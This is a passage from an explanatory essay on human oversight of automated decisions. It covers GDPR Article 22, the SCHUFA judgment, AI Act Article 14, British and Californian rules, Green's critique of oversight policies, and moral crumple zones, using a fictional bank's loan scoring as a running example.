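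A bank that lets a threshold alone decide every application therefore needs an exception. If an officer signs each refusal, the bank may argue that the decision isn't "solely" automated. Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 as requiring only that a person be present in the chain of decision, which a rubber stamp could satisfy. But Chiodo and colleagues point out that official guidance from 2018 already called for meaningful oversight, so the bank has a weak defence if the officer signs refusals without reading them.

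### The SCHUFA judgment

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender negative information about a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It called the factors and their weights a trade secret, and said its clients made the decisions.

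The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that division of labour. Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, and the German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. A score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

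The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand that information from the agency. She could demand it from the lender if the lender had automated its own decision, but a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores. The ruling did not ban credit scoring, but it means that an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions. The judges left the German court to determine whether German law provided one.

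Suppose the fictional bank buys its scores from an agency, and 150 of its 1,000 applicants score 20 or more. If the officers refuse 148 of them, the agency's score probably counts as the decision, even though an officer signed every letter. If they read the files and lend to 60 of the 150, it is harder to argue that the bank draws strongly on the score. The judges set no percentage as a threshold. An officer who studies each file and agrees with an accurate score may have the same refusal rate as one who reads nothing, so it would help the bank to record what its officers thought before they saw the score.

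If the bank calculates the score itself, there is no gap between agency and lender, because the bank both holds the score and makes the final decision. The judgment doesn't settle how much a bank officer must then contribute for the decision to no longer count as solely automated.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, setting requirements for the design of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit assessment. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

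| What overseers must be able to do | An example at the bank |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The officer knows that the model is less accurate for freelancers |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The officer knows that people tend to accept a suggested refusal |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows that 23 means a 23 per cent chance of default |
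| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can lend to somebody who scores 23 |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The officer can halt the letters without leaving a loan half paid |

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make this possible. It can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it (the "deployer"), or both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

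Nothing on the general list requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. A bank that automatically sends refusals at five o'clock unless an officer stops them could comply with Article 14 if its officers have the knowledge, time and authority to intervene. It might still need an exception under Article 22 for refusals that no officer reviewed. Conversely, an officer who must sign every refusal may lack the training that Article 14 is meant to ensure. Baum and Laux conclude that well-prepared supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than the human presence that Article 22 seems to require.

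The Act's provision on automation bias is the hardest to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can print a warning in the manual, but the bank using the software decides how many files an officer reviews in a day. The review experiments described earlier also give little reason to think awareness alone is enough to prevent the bias.

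These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment and law enforcement. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. Article 22 has applied since 2018, and the amendment to the AI Act does not suspend it.

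### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose main provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Scoring a loan applicant is profiling, so a loan officer who adds nothing to the score is unlikely to count as meaningfully involved.

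The consequences have changed more than the test. A British bank can now refuse loans automatically without meeting one of three exceptions, unless it uses sensitive data, such as health records, or relies on a legal basis that the Act excludes. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the law blog Inside Privacy.

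The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can specify what counts through regulations. Commentary published by Chambers, a legal directory, advises employers that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The regulator, the ICO, published its own interpretation for consultation in March 2026 as *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

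British intelligence services have a looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A veto that nobody ever used could therefore count as enough human involvement for an intelligence service, but probably not for a bank.

California defines human involvement in more detail. Regulations that the state approved in September 2025 under its Consumer Privacy Act require a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, a business that uses software for a significant decision must generally let people opt out, though there is an exception for businesses that let people appeal to a person who can overturn the result. Businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027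 to comply. The Consumer Privacy Act exempts much of the data that banks hold under federal financial law, so the rules may affect Californian employers more than lenders.

The four rules would treat an officer who signs every refusal unread somewhat differently:

| Rule | Human control required | Effect of the unread signature |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision not based solely on automated processing | Probably still an automated decision, which needs an exception |
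| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system | No help if the officer lacks the knowledge or means to intervene |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards | Probably an automated decision, usually lawful with safeguards |
| California's regulations | A reviewer who analyses the output and can change the decision | An automated decision, where the regulations apply |

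### Green's case against oversight rules

All these rules assume that a suitable person can oversee the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight and argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. If he is right, adding a reviewer does little to protect anyone from a flawed algorithm.

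Green also argues that ineffective oversight can do harm, because a government agency that promises human review can more easily justify an algorithm that the public would otherwise reject, and can blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails. Such promises are common. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, has cited human involvement as a key safeguard in its use of automation to detect benefit fraud.

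He proposed putting the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under such a rule, the department behind Robodebt would have had to defend its income averaging before sending any debt notices.

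The evidence for Green's first point is strong but uneven. Most of the bail judges made the algorithm's results worse, while the child-welfare hotline workers corrected some of their algorithm's faulty scores. His second point is about politics and is harder to test, because nobody can easily measure how many algorithms an agency would have abandoned without the promise of review. If an agency can't meet his burden of proof, officials go on deciding unaided, and they may be less accurate than the algorithm. The bail study suggests that unaided judgment isn't a safe default. An agency could address this by comparing the algorithm, its staff and the two together on the same cases, which would also provide the evidence it needs for Green's test.

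### Why people might still review decisions

One argument for human review is that people need someone to appeal to. An applicant who appeals can supply information that neither the software nor the first reviewer had. Most of the experiments with discouraging results gave reviewers little information beyond what the software had used, so they are weaker evidence about appeals.

Discretion is another reason, since no rule anticipates every case. An officer can take account of a signed contract for a better job even if the form has no box for it. But discretion also makes decisions less consistent, because the next officer may ignore the same contract. Studies of recruiters and judges suggest that many people use their discretion badly, which is a reason to check its results before expanding it.

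There is also a case for making a person responsible for giving reasons, answering questions and, if necessary, refusing to carry out a bad policy, because a chart of the model's factors can't do these things. But the argument works only if that person has enough authority to change the outcome. Otherwise, the applicant can complain to a named person but will still get the same answer.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that oversight is unreliable but argues that its quality depends on relationships among people. Professionals learn to judge difficult cases partly by consulting one another, and a score that looks certain may discourage them from asking. On this view, a bank should let its officers discuss doubtful files and report recurring faults to the model's developers. The proposal is plausible, but it is based on sociological theory and studies of expertise, and Banks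 does not report a test of whether such contact reduces errors.

These arguments support review on request better than a compulsory signature on every letter. If 15 of the 150 refused applicants appealed, an officer working a 40-hour week could spend more than two and a half hours on each appeal, instead of 2.4 minutes on each of 1,000 applications. But the bank would first have to answer Green's questions about whether to use the model at all, and it would still have to check a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

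### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the term to the human operators of complex automated systems. She argued that when such a system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, who may have had little control over it, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

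One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but their employer and the aircraft's designers had given them a job in which they seldom practised that kind of flying. Blaming the crash only on "pilot error" leaves this out.

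The fatal Uber crash of 2018, in which the operator had almost no warning, is a similar case. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the company expected her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, because touching either would turn off the self-driving mode. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes, and she had had nothing to do. Uber's developers had not programmed the software to recognize a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and investigators criticized the company's safety culture.

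Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame, since she was looking down before the crash, allegedly at her phone, but a person at fault can still carry blame that belongs to others. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way, which is an overstatement because the company reached a settlement with the victim's family.

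The European rules discussed above put their main duties on organizations. The GDPR binds the "controller", here the bank, not its officer, and the AI Act binds providers and deployers. This gives an officer some protection, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining whoever signed the letter, or an injured person from suing for negligence. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says who the person in the loop should be. The AI Act lets deployers choose that person, so a bank could give the role to a junior employee it can easily replace.

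### Explanation against responsibility

Somebody who shapes a decision can more reasonably be held responsible for it, but Chiodo and colleagues argue that more human involvement creates a trade-off. When an officer can only approve or block a refusal, it is easy to establish what the officer did, although the model's reasoning remains hidden. If the officer instead answers a dozen questions as the software works, the record shows much more about how the decision was made. But it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused a mistake.

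Suppose the software asks whether a loan applicant's overtime is regular. The officer answers no, so the software asks about savings, and the officer says they are too small to matter. The bank refuses the loan, but the applicant turns out to have been a good risk. An investigator could rerun the software with the first answer changed, but it might then ask about the employer instead of the savings, and nobody knows what the officer would have replied. The two answers may also have caused the refusal only in combination.

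Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. If the questions are the same for everyone, an investigator can often find the answer that mattered by changing one at a time. This is hardest when each answer determines the next question, as in a conversation with a language model. On the other side of the trade-off, a single signature makes it easy to identify somebody, but that person may be in the crumple zone, blamed for an error they had little control over.

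Chiodo and colleagues look to British asbestos law for cases where nobody can trace the cause. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and no one could prove which exposure caused the cancer. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A court might similarly divide liability for a harmful automated decision among the developer, the bank and the officer.

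The comparison is limited because a court can estimate exposure from years of employment, but there is no equivalent measure of how much a model, a threshold and an officer's answer each contributed. Proportional liability can also leave a victim without full compensation if one party can't pay. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma within months so that a victim could recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. A similar rule would let a wronged applicant claim from the bank, which could then pursue the developer.

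### Four conditions for effective oversight

Before blaming an overseer, an investigator should ask whether that person could have done the job. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed four conditions, which Chiodo and colleagues describe as individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Understanding:** the person knows enough about the system and the situation.
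- **Self-control:** the person can act on their own judgment.
- **Power to intervene:** the person can change what happens.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person's aims match the purpose of the oversight.

Article 14 covers understanding and the power to intervene in some detail. Its mention of automation bias touches on self-control, since an exhausted officer may know about the bias and still give in to it. Its list doesn't mention intentions. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans approved may fully understand the model and have full authority to override it, but use that authority for the wrong purpose, as the loan officers who re-entered applicants' figures seem to have done.

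The conditions are abstract, and Chiodo and colleagues object that they don't distinguish between kinds of human involvement. A person who can only stop a machine needs less understanding than one who has to correct its answer, but may need more self-control to stay alert. There is also no agreed threshold for meeting any of the conditions. Baum and Laux note the same difficulty with legal standards of effectiveness, because nobody has established what counts as "safe enough".

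Even so, the conditions help distinguish an overseer's failure from an employer's. Suppose the bank's officer approves a wrongful refusal after 2.4 minutes with the file. If she had never learned how to interpret the score, or needed a manager's permission to override it, the bank failed to give her understanding or power. If instead she had the training, the authority and an hour for the review, but signed without opening the file, much more of the blame is hers.
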